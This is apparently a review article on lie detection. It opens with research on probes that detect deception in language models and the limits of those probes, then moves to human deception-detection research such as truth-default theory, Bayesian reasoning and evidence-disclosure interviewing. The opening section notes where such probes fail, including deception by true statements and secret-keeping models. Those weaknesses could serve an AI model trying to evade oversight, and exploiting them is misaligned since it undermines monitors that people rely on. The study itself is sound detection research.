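| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| New probe (von Klinski) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

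All but one of the earlier probes scored below chance on compliance. The exception scored 0.956, but it was unreliable on other tests and got the persona-belief test completely backwards. The same training method can fail on one model and work on another. On compliance, the DolusChat probe scored 0.032 with Llama but 0.989 with Gemma 3, so a probe that passes on one model needs to be tested again on others.

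The role-play test also depends on a debatable definition of lying. von Klinski and colleagues call an answer a lie if it contradicts what the ordinary assistant would say, even if the user asked for the character. They chose this definition for safety, because a reader who believes the falsehood is misled either way. But a user who asks the model to play a flat-earther is not deceived when it does, and Natarajan and colleagues treat it as a fault when a probe flags fiction or harmless role-play, so no probe can satisfy both groups. A probe that passes this test detects statements the assistant would normally reject, which is different from detecting an intention to deceive.

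### An improved probe and its limits

The new probe in the table is as simple as the old ones and differs mainly in its training data. von Klinski and colleagues started with true and false statements about where cities are, what Spanish words mean and which symbols stand for chemical elements, along with negated versions such as "The city of Krasnodar is not in Russia." They then added questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer. In one example, the model is told to answer "No" to any question and is asked whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data include both possible answers and label "Yes" as honest, although it is disobedient and very unlikely. A probe that relies on obedience or likelihood to identify honest answers will therefore make mistakes on these examples in training.

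Most of the improvement came from the added questions. A probe trained on the same kinds of statements without them scored 0.105 on compliance and 0.885 on role-play with a shared instruction. Adding the questions raised these scores to 1.000 and about 0.98. On the two Gemma models, the new probe's AUROC on role-play ranged from 0.900 to 0.988. It was the only probe that stayed at or above 0.9 on all three models, although the DolusChat probe did slightly better in one comparison on Gemma 3.

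The role-play results are better evidence than the perfect compliance score, because the researchers designed the training data to remove the compliance confound but included no characters in it. The role-play averages still include some weak results. Fictional worlds were the hardest, and on Gemma 3 the probe reached only 0.693 for the Harry Potter wizard when both answers followed the same instruction.

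A probe can pass all three confound tests and still fail elsewhere. On Gemma 4, the "did you lie?" probe scored nearly perfectly on them but only 0.171 on role-play with a shared instruction. Something other than likelihood, persona belief or compliance must have caused the low score, and the new probe may have similar weaknesses that nobody has looked for.

The researchers have tested the new probe only on single questions with short answers, using models of up to 70 billion parameters. They have not tested it on long conversations, in which a model can gradually drift into a character and its internal representations may shift. They also have not tested it on the Liars' Bench scenarios or on models trained to keep a secret, the two settings in which earlier probes did worst. They report only AUROC, so it is unknown how many honest answers the probe would flag at a usable threshold, or whether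 a threshold set on one kind of conversation would suit another.

This training also does not cover deception by true statements, because the probe learned from statements that were plainly true or plainly false. If a model misleads someone this way, as the student does when she says that she never got up from her chair, the answer contains no falsehood for the probe to find.

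## Judging a statement against facts, motives and normal behaviour

An interviewer who had already heard the partner's confession would not believe the student's claim that "I never got up from my chair", however calmly the student said it. She would know something about the situation that the student hoped she didn't, so she would not need any sign of lying.

Levine thinks people catch most lies this way. His truth-default theory is also an account of why they miss so many.

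### Why people believe by default

Truth-default theory (Levine, 2014) goes further than the truth bias found in experiments. According to the theory, people in ordinary conversation don't consider the possibility of a lie at all unless something prompts them. Levine thinks this default is useful because most people are honest most of the time and because communication could not work without it. In IAI's *When to believe lies*, he argues that if nobody could take anything on trust, people would have to assess every piece of information they received and would get very little else done.

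A lie told to an unsuspecting person nearly always works. Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, gives the example of confederates, the assistants who, like the partner in the cheating game, pose as ordinary participants in psychology experiments. Real participants almost never suspect them, so people's accuracy at detecting this lie is close to zero, compared with 54% when a researcher asks them to look for lies.

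Levine calls anything that breaks the default assumption of honesty a *trigger*. Triggers include an apparent motive to lie, a dishonest manner, a story that contradicts itself or the known facts, and a warning from someone else. A strong enough trigger makes the listener suspicious and leads her to look for evidence. The trigger itself may be poor evidence, since a shifty manner can prompt an inquiry that clears the speaker.

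Suspicion alone doesn't make judges more accurate. When researchers warn them to expect lies, they catch more lies but disbelieve more truths, and the two effects roughly cancel out. Levine argues that when judges have only a speaker's manner to go on, their accuracy depends on who the speaker is, because some liars are smooth and some honest people are awkward. Observers tend to agree about these speakers, whom he calls *mismatched*, so they all make the same mistakes. Quick, intuitive judgements therefore work well in experiments with few mismatched speakers and badly in those with many. Thinking harder helps only if the content of the statement gives judges something to assess.

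Thinking harder should help a listener detect lies if she knows the situation well enough to check what she hears. The theory therefore predicts that people will catch lies mainly through evidence, informants and confessions, none of which depends on how honest the liar looks.

Street (2015) objects in *ALIED* that the list of triggers is open-ended. If anything that makes a listener suspicious counts as a trigger, no observation of a suspicious listener could contradict the theory. Levine makes a similar complaint about cue theorists who explain every failure by saying the stakes were too low. The theory's prediction about how lies come to light is easier to test.

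### How people say they discovered lies

In 2002, Hee Sun Park, Levine and three colleagues asked college students to recall a lie they had detected and explain how they did so. According to the psychologist Nuria Sanchez's summary of the results, the students discovered most of the lies through other people, physical evidence, the liar's confession or a conflict with something they already knew. Most of the liars were friends, partners or relatives, and the students typically found out hours, weeks or months later. Judges in a standard laboratory experiment watch strangers and must decide immediately, so they cannot use most of these sources of information.

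Several later surveys had similar results. Masip and Sanchez combined the four studies available in 2019 and found that 82% of the indicators people mentioned were non-behavioural and 17% were behavioural.

In a further survey by the same two researchers, *Do people detect deception the way they think they do?* (Sánchez and Masip, 2020), 70 students first said how they believed lies can be detected, then how they had detected lies themselves. The 26 students who described one particular lie had named an average of 4.8 behavioural cues and 0.3 pieces of contextual information when giving their beliefs, but mentioned 3.1 behavioural cues and 1.8 pieces of contextual information when describing that lie. Recalling an actual case moved the answers towards context, as in earlier research, but this time the students still mentioned behavioural cues more often.

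In one student's account, a friend was vague about a visit to the doctor and kept changing the subject. The student asked the friend's sister, who said the friend was having tests for suspected breast cancer. When the student confronted the friend, the friend admitted hiding it. The friend's behaviour aroused suspicion, but the sister's report and the admission revealed the truth. A simple count of everything the student mentioned mixes these two kinds of evidence. Sánchez and Masip think such mixing was common in their study, perhaps because two-thirds of the participants were studying criminology and tried to be thorough. They recommend asking separately about what made people suspicious and what confirmed it.

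The main weakness of this evidence is that people can recall only the lies they discovered, and better questions would not remove it. Lies that leave evidence behind are more likely to be discovered. Someone who correctly sensed a lie from a friend's face but never got confirmation might not count it as a detected lie. The surveys also leave out false accusations, so they do not measure how often a third party's tip is wrong about an honest person. The 82% figure describes only how known lies were discovered, so it does not measure any method's accuracy.

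### Giving judges some background

Experiments can measure accuracy because the researchers know who lied. In 2010, J. Pete Blair, Levine and Allison Shaw tested the use of *content in context*, interpreting what a speaker says in light of facts about the situation. For example, when judges assessed statements about a theft, the researchers told some of them where it had happened and what had been stolen. Sanchez reports that across eight experiments, judges with background information were right 75% of the time, compared with 57% for judges who had only the speaker's behaviour to go on.

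Suppose the student explains a run of correct answers by saying, "We just got some easy ones at the end." A judge who knows nothing about the game has no reason to doubt her, but one who knows that all the questions were very hard has good reason to, regardless of how she says it.

The extra 18 points probably did not come from better behavioural cues. Reid's *Research confirms detection of deception substantially better than chance* (2010), an article from a company that trains interrogators, quotes the researchers as saying that in all but one study, only the background information varied between conditions. But according to Street, the background helped only when the researchers encouraged judges to pay attention to it. Giving interviewers a case file may therefore achieve little if they still concentrate on the suspect's behaviour.

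An accuracy of 75% is a large improvement but still leaves a lot of doubt about any one person. If judges are equally accurate on lies and truths, knowing the background raises the likelihood ratio of a "lie" verdict from about 1.3 to 3, the same as for a flag at the imaginary checkpoint.

People can also use their own background knowledge to judge a statement. In 1989, James Stiff and colleagues proposed that observers who are familiar with a type of situation can picture what the speaker describes and judge whether it could have happened. Social Science Space's *Putting the Detective Work in Lie Detection* (2015) describes an experiment, cited by Levine, in which college students' accuracy was close to chance but rose to 69% when the interviews concerned issues on their own campuses.

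### When the background gives away the answer

A motive is another kind of background. In an experiment that Charles Bond and colleagues published in 2013, speakers had an incentive either to lie or to tell the truth, and the incentive predicted perfectly which they did. Sanchez gives the results for three groups of judges:

| What the judges had | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The speaker's visible behaviour | 51% |
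| The behaviour and the speaker's incentive | 76% |
| The incentive alone | 97% |

Seeing the speaker lowered the judges' accuracy by 21 percentage points, to 76%. That is about what one would expect if they followed the incentive in slightly more than half of the cases and the speaker's behaviour in the rest. Street suggests that judges give behaviour too much weight because it may be more vivid than an abstract fact about incentives. He also calls their use of behaviour reasonable because they still scored nearly 80%, but that accuracy must have come from the incentive, since the group that had only behaviour was at chance.

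The 97% also shows how easily an experiment can end up testing only whether judges understand the background information. If that information settles the matter, the speaker's statement is irrelevant. Blair, Levine and Shaw give the example of Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, in which confederates gave obviously wrong answers about the lengths of lines to see whether the real participant would go along with them. Anyone who knew the purpose of the experiment could have identified all of those lies without listening to the answers.

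In most of the content-in-context experiments, the background evidently did not settle every case, since judges were still wrong a quarter of the time. But the size of the gain depends on how informative the researchers made the background. Vaguer facts would have lowered accuracy, and a video of the theft would have made it close to perfect. The 75% is therefore not a general figure for how well people detect lies from context, in the way that 54% is for unaided judgement. Bond and his colleagues included a useful control, a group that received the background but no statement. If such a group does as well as the others, the judges who do see the statement are not comparing it with the facts.

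This objection applies less to the campus experiment, because the students already had the knowledge and had to work out for themselves how it was relevant to each interview.

In reply, Levine (2022) advises interviewers in *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection* to investigate before they interview, so that they know what to ask and can understand the answers. On this view, an experiment that gives judges the facts of a case resembles good police work more closely than one that withholds them. This is a fair reply, but it depends on the facts existing and the investigator finding them, and the experiments provide no estimate of how often that happens.

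### What is normal for the setting and the person

An interviewer can also compare a statement with what people usually say in that setting. In *Contextual considerations for deception production and detection in forensic interviews* (2023), Markowitz, Hancock and colleagues argue that this is necessary because signs of lying change with the circumstances. They describe studies in which people with less accurate online dating profiles expressed less negative emotion than others, while people who gave false opinions about abortion or their friends expressed more. Valerie Hauch and colleagues found in a meta-analysis of more than 40 studies that liars used more words than honest people online but fewer in interviews and in person.

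Markowitz and his colleagues attribute such reversals to three aspects of context: the liar's thoughts and feelings, the liar's goals, and the conventions of the setting. Dating profiles are advertisements, so someone who embellishes one has a reason to sound cheerful. The explanation is sensible, but it came after the results. Small studies of weak cues will sometimes point in opposite directions by chance, and a theory with three flexible factors could explain almost any pair of opposite results. The theory would be more persuasive if it correctly predicted the direction of a cue in a new setting. The researchers acknowledge that the evidence on the first factor, the liar's thoughts and feelings, is mixed.

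Normal behaviour also varies from person to person. Levine writes that he is dyslexic and has no visual memory, so he could not give a visually detailed account of something he had really seen, and might transpose things in describing it. Someone who judged his honesty by the amount of detail would probably misjudge him, while a friend would know why he gave so little. Honest autistic people can also seem deceptive because of how they come across. Knowing the person helps a judge avoid treating traits unrelated to honesty as evidence of deception.

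Someone who lies often is more likely to be lying now, and has left more earlier statements to compare with the facts. Markowitz and his colleagues point out that practised liars may also be better at hiding their lies, so it's unclear whether they are easier to catch.

### Falling back on context when cues are weak

Chris Street's adaptive lie detector account (ALIED) is the main rival to truth-default theory in explaining how people use this kind of information. Street distinguishes *individuating information*, which concerns the particular statement, from *context-general information*, which applies to many statements. The amount of detail in the student's denial is individuating, and so is a confession that the denial was false. "Most people are honest" and "salespeople often lie to me" are context-general. Street uses "context" mainly to mean context-general information, whereas here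 it also includes confessions and incentives.

According to ALIED, people rely on information specific to a statement when that information is good and fall back on general expectations when it is poor. Behaviour is usually a poor guide and most people are honest most of the time, so a listener who has to guess will usually guess that a statement is true. On this account, truth bias is a sensible guess, and it would become a bias towards disbelief wherever people expected lies.

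Street, Bischof and colleagues (2015), in *Inferring Others’ Hidden Thoughts*, tested this with 80 people and an imaginary version of the cheating game. They told participants that more than 450 people had played a trivia game and that all of them had denied cheating. The experiment then had three stages:

1. Participants learned how reliable four cues were, such as a higher-pitched voice or silent pauses. Each cue appeared in 40 cases, and participants guessed whether the player was lying and then found out. Depending on the cue, between 20% and 80% of the players who showed it were honest.
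2. The researchers told half of the participants that the game was easy, so most players had no need to cheat. They told the others that it was so hard that most of the successful players must have cheated.
3. Participants judged 80 new players, each described by one cue, and received no feedback.

When half of the players who showed a cue were honest, making the cue useless, participants who thought the game was easy judged 67% of denials to be true, compared with 41% for those who thought it was hard. This gap shrank as the cues became more informative about either honesty or lying, as ALIED predicts.

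The researchers then tested whether participants had combined the cue with the context or used only the more informative of the two. They fitted a model of each strategy to the averaged results. The model that combined them, using Bayes' rule, was off by 6.8 percentage points on average and the other by 9.4, but the difference was not statistically significant. When they fitted the models to each participant separately, both did about equally well.

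The gap can shrink without people switching from one source to the other. In the fitted Bayesian model, participants acted as though about 60% of the players were honest in the easy game and 40% in the hard one. With a useless cue, the model's estimates stay at 60% and 40%. With a cue that indicates honesty 80% of the time, they rise to 86% and 73%. The context has the same weight in both calculations, but it changes the percentage less in the second because the cue has already moved both estimates towards 100%.

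The experiment was also much simpler than real conversation, where listeners do not see cues one at a time and nobody tells them afterwards whether the speaker lied. ALIED is a theory of how people reach a verdict, and Street stresses that a sensible method can still lead to wrong verdicts if the person has mistaken beliefs about cues or the setting.

ALIED and truth-default theory are hard to separate by experiment. Levine and Street (2024), in *Lie–truth judgments*, agree that their theories make many of the same predictions about behaviour, but they disagree about the process behind it. In Street's ALIED, people weigh evidence in the same way whether they end up believing or disbelieving, while in Levine's truth-default theory, belief is passive and only disbelief needs a trigger.

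Levine says he has never seen a bias towards disbelief in his own data. The participants who judged 41% of denials to be true did show this bias, although this could still fit his theory if being told that most players had cheated counts as a trigger. Street also reports that truth bias shrinks or disappears when people can answer "unsure", which suggests that at least part of the bias comes from guessing. He recommends giving that option to anyone whose job is to judge credibility.

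A stronger test would vary both what people expect and how many speakers actually lie. Levine found in experiments that accuracy rises with the share of honest messages. Street accepts this but attributes it to participants' expectation of honesty. If participants expected most people to lie and the cues were weak, ALIED predicts that accuracy would rise with the share of lies, whereas accuracy should fall if people believe by default whatever the setting.

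### Weighing a cue against a record

People may or may not reason by Bayes' rule, but the rule gives a standard for how much each piece of evidence should count. In odds form, it is the calculation already used for the checkpoint:

Odds of a lie after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if lying) / P(evidence if honest)

The fraction is the likelihood ratio. Suppose the odds that the student's denial is a lie start at 1 to 4, a probability of 20%, and that an electronic clip on the answer folder records when somebody opens it. The percentages in this table are invented.

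| Evidence | Share of liars | Share of honest students | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a lie afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She pauses before answering | 60% | 50% | 1.2 | 23% |
| She badly needs the money | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 27% |
| The clip recorded an opening | 80% | 4% | 20 | 83% |
| The clip recorded no opening | 20% | 96% | 0.21 | 5% |

The clip's record is nearly conclusive, whereas the pause barely changes the estimate. It would take more than 16 independent cues as weak as the pause to match one recorded opening, and real cues are rarely independent. The record can also clear an honest student, which confident eye contact could not do.

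The record is strong evidence because it seldom shows an opening when a student is honest. Bond and his colleagues' incentives were powerful evidence for the same reason. Coming from outside the student's statement does not by itself make evidence strong. A fact about the student's finances also comes from outside, but it is little better evidence than the pause because most honest students in this example need the money too.

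### Plausibility: a cue or a judgement?

Researchers disagree about whether plausibility is a cue to deception. DePaulo and her colleagues included it among their cues, and Vrij has proposed it as a verbal cue. Levine argues that a cue must be something an observer can count or time, such as pauses or details. Plausibility depends on what a statement means and what the listener knows.

He illustrates this with an imaginary article that reports 36% accuracy in detecting lies. Any reader can see that 36% is poor, but one who knows the research will also find it implausible, because it is three standard deviations below the average and few known mechanisms would make people do worse than chance.

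The same distinction applies to details. Counting how many details a statement contains, or how many someone could in principle check, produces a cue. Judging the content means asking whether the details make sense together and fit what else is known. If the student says that the phone rang during question six, a coder adds one detail to the total, while an interviewer who knows that it rang during question three learns that the statement conflicts with the facts.

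If plausibility is a cue, its small average effect across past studies indicates how useful it will be. If Levine is right, that average is a poor guide, because the people who rated plausibility in those studies often knew little about the events. Researchers could test this by asking informed and uninformed people to rate the same statements, then comparing how well each group's ratings separate lies from truths. The content-in-context experiments come close to such a test, although they mainly measured the final verdict.

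Levine's view is hard to disprove. He says that content becomes more useful as the listener understands the context better, so if informed judges failed to detect lies, he could always reply that they had not known enough. To avoid this, researchers would have to specify beforehand which facts should be enough and what accuracy they expect.

A judgement of plausibility can also go wrong because unlikely things happen. A student who really did guess four hard answers correctly in a row has an implausible story. Levine accepts that such judgements are provisional. He advises interviewers to check whatever details they can and revise their opinion as new information comes in.

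### Honest people with motives

Almost everyone in the cheating game wants the prize, including the students who don't cheat. If honest students and liars all want it, that motive has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not affect the verdict. An interviewer who treats it as a sign of guilt will suspect everyone equally or, worse, suspect whoever mentions needing money.

The absence of a motive can be more informative than its presence. In the table, 10% of liars and 40% of honest students do not badly need the money, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.25. Learning that a student does not badly need the money would lower the probability that she is lying from 20% to about 6%, while learning that she does would raise it only to 27%.

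Interviewers can easily count a motive twice. If they first suspected the student because she needed money, the initial odds already include that fact. Multiplying the odds by 1.5 when her need for money comes up again in the interview would make the case look stronger without any new evidence.

Levine's theory addresses this problem by treating a motive only as a trigger for seeking evidence, not as a substitute for it. He recommends trusting people where honesty is common and being fooled does little harm, and being suspicious where lies are frequent or harmful.

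### Records that are wrong

The strength of a record as evidence depends heavily on its error rate. Suppose the clip is faulty and registers an opening in 16% of honest games instead of 4%. It still records 80% of the liars, but its likelihood ratio falls from 20 to 5, and a recorded opening now raises the probability of a lie to 56%, not 83%. An interviewer who did not know about the fault would be far too confident. Even an accurate record of an opening may not show that the student lied, since the partner could have opened the folder while the student was looking away.

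Confessions can also mislead. Alceste, Jones and Kassin (2020), in *Facts Only the Perpetrator Could Have Known?*, examine contamination, in which an interrogator reveals details of a crime to a suspect. If an innocent suspect later confesses, the confession can include those details. Its close match with the facts of the crime then looks like proof that the suspect was there, but it is weak evidence because the interrogator supplied those facts.

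This is a serious difficulty for any method that tests statements against the evidence. Agreement between a confession and the case file supports the confession only if the suspect could not have learned the details in another way. A recording of the whole interrogation would let someone check who mentioned each detail first. Interviewers who investigate beforehand, as Levine advises, also need to control what they disclose. His recommendations to ask open-ended, non-leading questions and to time the disclosure of evidence carefully would help.

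### When context feeds prejudice

Context-general information includes stereotypes. Someone who believes that politicians or salespeople usually lie will be inclined to disbelieve the next one she meets, whatever he says. Street acknowledges that relying only on such information leads to systematic bias. Police officers tend to expect suspects to lie, and some studies have found that officers disbelieve people too often.

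Group membership can affect judgements without this being obvious from the verdicts. Markowitz and his colleagues describe research by Paige Lloyd and others in which White students judged whether Black and White speakers were telling the truth. The students were more inclined to believe the Black speakers, and this tendency was strongly related to their wish not to appear prejudiced. But in an eye-tracking experiment from the same paper, participants looked more at the word "lie" when the speaker was Black. Verdicts that treat Black speakers equally or even generously are therefore weak evidence that race played no part.

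Bayes' rule does not protect against a prejudiced starting point. Suppose an officer wrongly believes that half the members of some group lie to her, when the true figure is one in five. If she hears a pause with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, she will put the probability of a lie at 55%, when it should be 23%. If she instead finds a contradicting record with a ratio of 20, she will put it at 95%, when it should be 83%. Her prejudice distorts her estimate much more when she has only a weak cue, which is also when people in Street's experiment relied most on what they had heard about the group.

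Levine's advice would remove some of this harm. Ignoring demeanour protects honest people whose manner looks suspicious, and checking a statement against specific facts leaves less room for general expectations. But he also says that an interviewer should understand a speaker's personal background and culture, as part of the context needed to interpret what the speaker says. An interviewer could use the same knowledge to prejudge how honest people of that background are, and the advice to learn more about the context includes no safeguard against this.

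## Questioning that brings out checkable information

In the content-in-context experiments, judges received a finished statement and some facts to compare it with. An interviewer is in a better position because her questions affect what the statement contains. If she never asks what the student touched while the experimenter was out of the room, the statement may not include any claim that a fingerprint on the answer folder could contradict.

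Questions can help by putting a liar under enough strain to make cues stronger, or by getting her to commit to claims that somebody can check. Levine adds in *Active Deception Detection* that an interviewer can also encourage people to admit the truth. Encouraging admissions explains much of the highest accuracy that researchers have reported.

### Making lying harder

Aldert Vrij and his colleagues developed the *cognitive approach*, which tries to increase the extra mental effort that lying is supposed to require. Vrij, Fisher and Blank (2017) divide it into three techniques:

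- Imposing mental load: the interviewer might ask for the events in reverse order. A liar should find this harder than someone who is only remembering.
- Encouraging the speaker to say more: an honest person can usually add details from memory, while a liar has to make them up and risks a mistake each time.
- Asking unexpected questions: the student has probably prepared for "Did you cheat?" but not for a question about how the pair settled on their answer to question eight.

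To help detect a lie, an unexpected question has to be about the false part of the story. A student who cheated can remember who sat nearer to the door as easily as one who didn't, so asking about that doesn't help tell them apart.

Vrij and his co-authors pooled studies of the approach, 14 of which compared it directly with standard interviewing. Overall accuracy was 71% with the cognitive approach and 56% with the standard one. Accuracy on lies rose from 47% to 67%, and accuracy on truths from 57% to 67%. (The overall figures are higher than the averages of the separate ones, presumably because some studies reported only a total.)

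Levine, Blair and Carpenter (2018), in *A critical look at meta-analytic evidence for the cognitive approach*, reanalysed the data and concluded that the advantage was much smaller. They objected that the original analysis had mixed studies in which people judged the interviews with studies in which a statistical program found the combination of measured cues that best separated lies from truths. The second method is prone to overfitting. They also found that accuracy in the standard interviews was unusually low, which would make any alternative look good, and that the most favourable results came from the least reliable data.

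Mixing results from statistical classification and human judges makes the comparison hard to interpret. Statistical classification averaged 67.9% in Hartwig and Bond's 2014 synthesis, which covered 26,866 messages from many kinds of study, while human judges average 54%. The cognitive approach's 71% is a small improvement on the statistical average but excellent for human judges. The control group's 56% is poor for statistical classification but normal for human judges. Vrij and his co-authors replied that the reanalysis supported their main finding. The cognitive approach kept an advantage in the reanalysis, so the dispute is mostly about the size of the effect.

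Another meta-analysis, *Does the cognitive approach to lie detection improve the accuracy of human observers?* (Mac Giolla and Luke, 2020), examined whether the approach helps people who are listening to a suspect. It reviewed 23 studies with nearly 3,000 participants and found that naive observers averaged only 52% accuracy, according to ZME Science's *How to spot a liar*. Untrained people evidently don't notice whatever stronger cues harder questions may produce.

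The interviewer can also use unexpected questions without relying on cues. If she asks both partners separately how they settled on an answer and they give incompatible accounts, she has a contradiction to investigate, even if neither of them paused or looked uncomfortable.

### Keeping the evidence back

The *strategic use of evidence* technique is designed to produce contradictions of this kind. It relies on guilty and innocent suspects choosing to say different things. *Police officers' use of evidence to elicit admissions* explains that guilty suspects who deny a crime, and don't know what the investigator has found, typically give statements that conflict with the evidence. Innocent suspects are usually more forthcoming, so their statements conflict with it much less.

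An interview of this kind has five steps:

1. Before the interview, list the known facts and every innocent explanation for each of them.
2. Ask the suspect for a free account of what happened, and don't interrupt.
3. Ask specific questions that give the suspect a chance to mention each innocent explanation, without revealing the evidence.
4. Disclose the evidence and ask the suspect to explain any conflict with it.
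5. Compare the whole account with the evidence.

In this example, the interviewer knows that the student's fingerprints are on the answer folder. The student may have copied the answers, or she may have moved the folder to reach scrap paper. The table shows how the interview might go in each case.

| Stage of the interview | Student who copied the answers | Student who only moved the folder |
|---|---|---|
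| Free account | The pair sat and discussed the last question | The pair talked, and she moved a folder to get some paper |
| Where she went in the room | Nowhere | To the side table |
| What she touched | Her pencil and answer sheet | The folder and the paper |
| Interviewer reveals the fingerprints | She now recalls moving the folder | She has already explained them |

If the interviewer had started with the fingerprints, the first student could have said that she moved the folder to get some paper, and the two accounts would have matched. The specific questions also matter, because without them she could have said after the disclosure that she had moved the folder but hadn't thought it worth mentioning.

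A hypothetical example shows how much it helps to ask about the folder before revealing the fingerprints. Suppose that, among students whose fingerprints are on the folder, the initial odds of lying are 3 to 4, or a 43% probability. If 60% of the liars deny touching the folder, and 5% of the honest students also deny it because they have forgotten, a denial has a likelihood ratio of 12 and raises the probability of a lie to 90%. If the student mentions moving the folder, the probability falls to 24%. When the interviewer reveals the fingerprints first, nearly everyone admits touching the folder, so the answer barely changes the probability.

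The calculation is sensitive to how many honest students forgot moving the folder. If 20% had forgotten, a denial would raise the probability only to 69%. Someone questioned months later could easily have forgotten such a trivial action.

*Strategic Use of Evidence During Police Interviews* (Hartwig et al., 2006) describes a test of the technique in which 82 Swedish police trainees interviewed 82 people playing suspects. Half of the interviewers were first trained to use evidence strategically. They correctly judged whether a suspect was lying 85.4% of the time, compared with 56.1% for the untrained interviewers. Liars also contradicted the evidence more when a trained interviewer questioned them, which is how the technique is supposed to work.

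The trained group did about equally well on lies and truths, so their verdict of "lying" had a likelihood ratio of nearly 6, compared with about 1.3 for the untrained group. However, each group conducted only 41 interviews, and the trained group's 35 correct verdicts are compatible with a long-run accuracy anywhere from about 72% to 93%. The trainees also had three relevant pieces of evidence, while an officer starting an investigation may have none.

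Later research supports the mechanism more directly than it supports the accuracy figure. Polman, Luther and colleagues, in *Examining the effects of evidence disclosure timing and strength*, summarise earlier findings that late disclosure leads guilty suspects to contradict both the evidence and themselves more often. *A meta-analytic review of the timing for disclosing evidence when interviewing suspects* updates a 2014 synthesis by Hartwig and others and adds *gradual* disclosure, in which the interviewer reveals the evidence one piece at a time. The review measures contradictions rather than correct verdicts, and it compares gradual disclosure with the other methods only for guilty suspects. Calculating a likelihood ratio for gradual disclosure would also require knowing how often innocent suspects contradict the evidence under that method.

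Interviewers need practice to hold back what they know. In *Using Large Language Model Based AI Suspects*, Li, Granhag and colleagues (2025) had trainees practise on suspects played by a language model. They report preliminary evidence that the skill carried over to mock suspect interviews.

Withholding evidence can also be controversial in a real case. *Strategic Disclosure of Evidence* brings together opposing arguments from psychology and law about when police should reveal their evidence. A lawyer who doesn't know the evidence can't easily advise a client whether to answer questions, and a suspect who stays silent gives the interviewer no account to compare with the evidence.

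An interviewer with no evidence can still ask for an account that would be easy to check, and then check it. *Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements* (2021), a meta-analysis of the verifiability approach, found that honest people gave more checkable details than liars, and that the difference was substantially larger when the statement was a suspect's alibi. The difference was smaller when speakers had an incentive to appear credible, as real suspects nearly always do. But calling the café where a suspect claims to have been is likely to be more informative than counting the details in the alibi, and it works even if a liar provides as many as an honest person.

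### How much the choice of questions matters

Levine, Blair and Clare (2014), in *Diagnostic Utility*, tested whether an interviewer could improve judgements just by asking better questions. They define *diagnostic utility* as how useful information is for reaching the correct conclusion. In six studies of interviews about the cheating game, subtle changes in the questions moved accuracy well above or below chance.

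The last study compared three sets of questions. The first set asked whether the student found the trivia difficult, whether cheating had occurred, and "Why should I believe you?" The second added questions about the student's experience with trivia games and what the partner would say. The third asked for a detailed account of the game, how the student knew each correct answer, and what happened when the experimenter left.

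Buckley and Fränz (2016), in *Deception Detection*, repeated this study with 52 international military officers at the Naval Postgraduate School in California. The table gives the accuracy of people who watched the interviews.

| Questions | Experts, original study | Non-experts, original study | Officers, Buckley and Fränz |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 29% | 39% | 36% |
| Second set | 64% | 67% | 55% |
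| Third set | 72% | 73% | 70% |

The third set of questions probably works because it asks for information that should differ between true and false accounts. A student who knew an answer can say where she learned it, while one who copied several very hard answers needs a believable source for each. Asking a student what her partner will say in his interview also reminds her that he may contradict her.

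The first set of questions gives an honest student little chance to provide evidence. She can't prove that she didn't cheat, and being asked to justify herself may make her sound defensive. Levine warns that badly designed questions can make honest people seem nervous and uncertain, according to Social Science Space. In the replication, the first set produced almost exactly the 36% accuracy that an earlier article had reported and that Levine had used as an example of an implausible finding.

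Experience did not keep people from being misled by poor questions. In the fourth and fifth of the original studies, the interviews misled federal investigators but not students. The California officers who had conducted interviews at work did not perform significantly better than those who had not.

Buckley and Fränz used the same 12 recordings, so the agreement between their studies is weaker evidence than it appears. Each set of questions was used in only four interviews, two with liars and two with honest students, each with a different student. If the interviews using the first set happened to include a confident liar and an awkward honest student, viewers would do badly whatever the interviewer asked. The replication shows that new viewers have the same difficulty with these recordings. To show that the questions cause the difficulty, researchers would need to randomly assign many more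 students to each set of questions.

The first three of the original studies provide some further support, since good questions led to accuracy above 70% among both students and experienced judges. The exact size of the improvement is still uncertain.

### Interviewers who were almost never wrong

The highest accuracies come from a study in which experts chose their own questions. Levine, Clare and colleagues (2014), in *Expertise in Deception Detection Involves Actively Prompting Diagnostic Information*, had one expert interview 33 students who had played the cheating game. He judged all 33 correctly. Five other experts then conducted 89 interviews and were right 97.8% of the time about whether anyone had cheated.

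Jarrett (2014), in *Decades of lie detection research has been unrealistic*, describes the first expert's interviews, which lasted about four minutes. The expert asked how the students knew their correct answers, how someone might cheat and what their partner would say when interviewed. He also threatened an investigation if a student had cheated to sabotage the research, but said that cheating for money wouldn't be so bad. Only four of the 33 students had cheated, and all four confessed before their interviews ended.

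In the second experiment, US federal agents conducted interviews that lasted between 3 and 18 minutes. Cheating had occurred in 40 of the 89 cases, and the agents obtained admissions in 34 of those 40. Nobody confessed falsely in either experiment.

Most of the agents' accuracy came from confessions. An interviewer who accepted all 34 admissions and believed everyone else would have been right in 83 of the 89 cases, or 93%. The agents were right in 87. They added four correct verdicts by judging people who kept denying that they had cheated. That is impressive given that only six of those denials were false, but six cases are too few to show how reliable the skill is. In some cases the partner had cheated, so the student could tell the truth by reporting the partner without admitting to anything.

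Vrij, Meissner and Kassin (2015) criticised the study in *Problems in expert deception detection and the risk of false confessions*. Levine and Blair (2018) say in *Accurate expert deception detection* that these critics dismissed the results as a product of the method. Levine and Blair reply that high accuracy is possible when the content of a statement is informative and the interviewer can encourage an honest confession, and that these conditions are common outside the laboratory.

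That may be true of a manager who questions an employee soon after money goes missing from a till. It's less likely when a confession could lead to years in prison or the suspect has a lawyer. In the cheating game, the interviewer also knows what kind of wrongdoing to ask about, and the researchers know how the pair obtained their answers. The two experiments show that skilled questioning can work extremely well in this situation, but they don't measure its accuracy in a murder investigation or a customs interview.

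### Taking part in the conversation

Although participants in a conversation can ask about anything that seems odd, Levine concludes in *Active Deception Detection* that interacting with a speaker or asking questions gives about the same results as passive observation, unless the questions serve a useful purpose. Interpersonal deception theory, by contrast, suggests that participants should judge a conversation differently from observers, because speaker and listener keep responding to each other.

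Ordinary questions often produce answers that both liars and honest people could give. If the interviewer asks how the game went, the student can say it was difficult but fun, whether or not she cheated. Asking more questions like this gives the interviewer more behaviour to interpret, but the cues in that behaviour are still weak.

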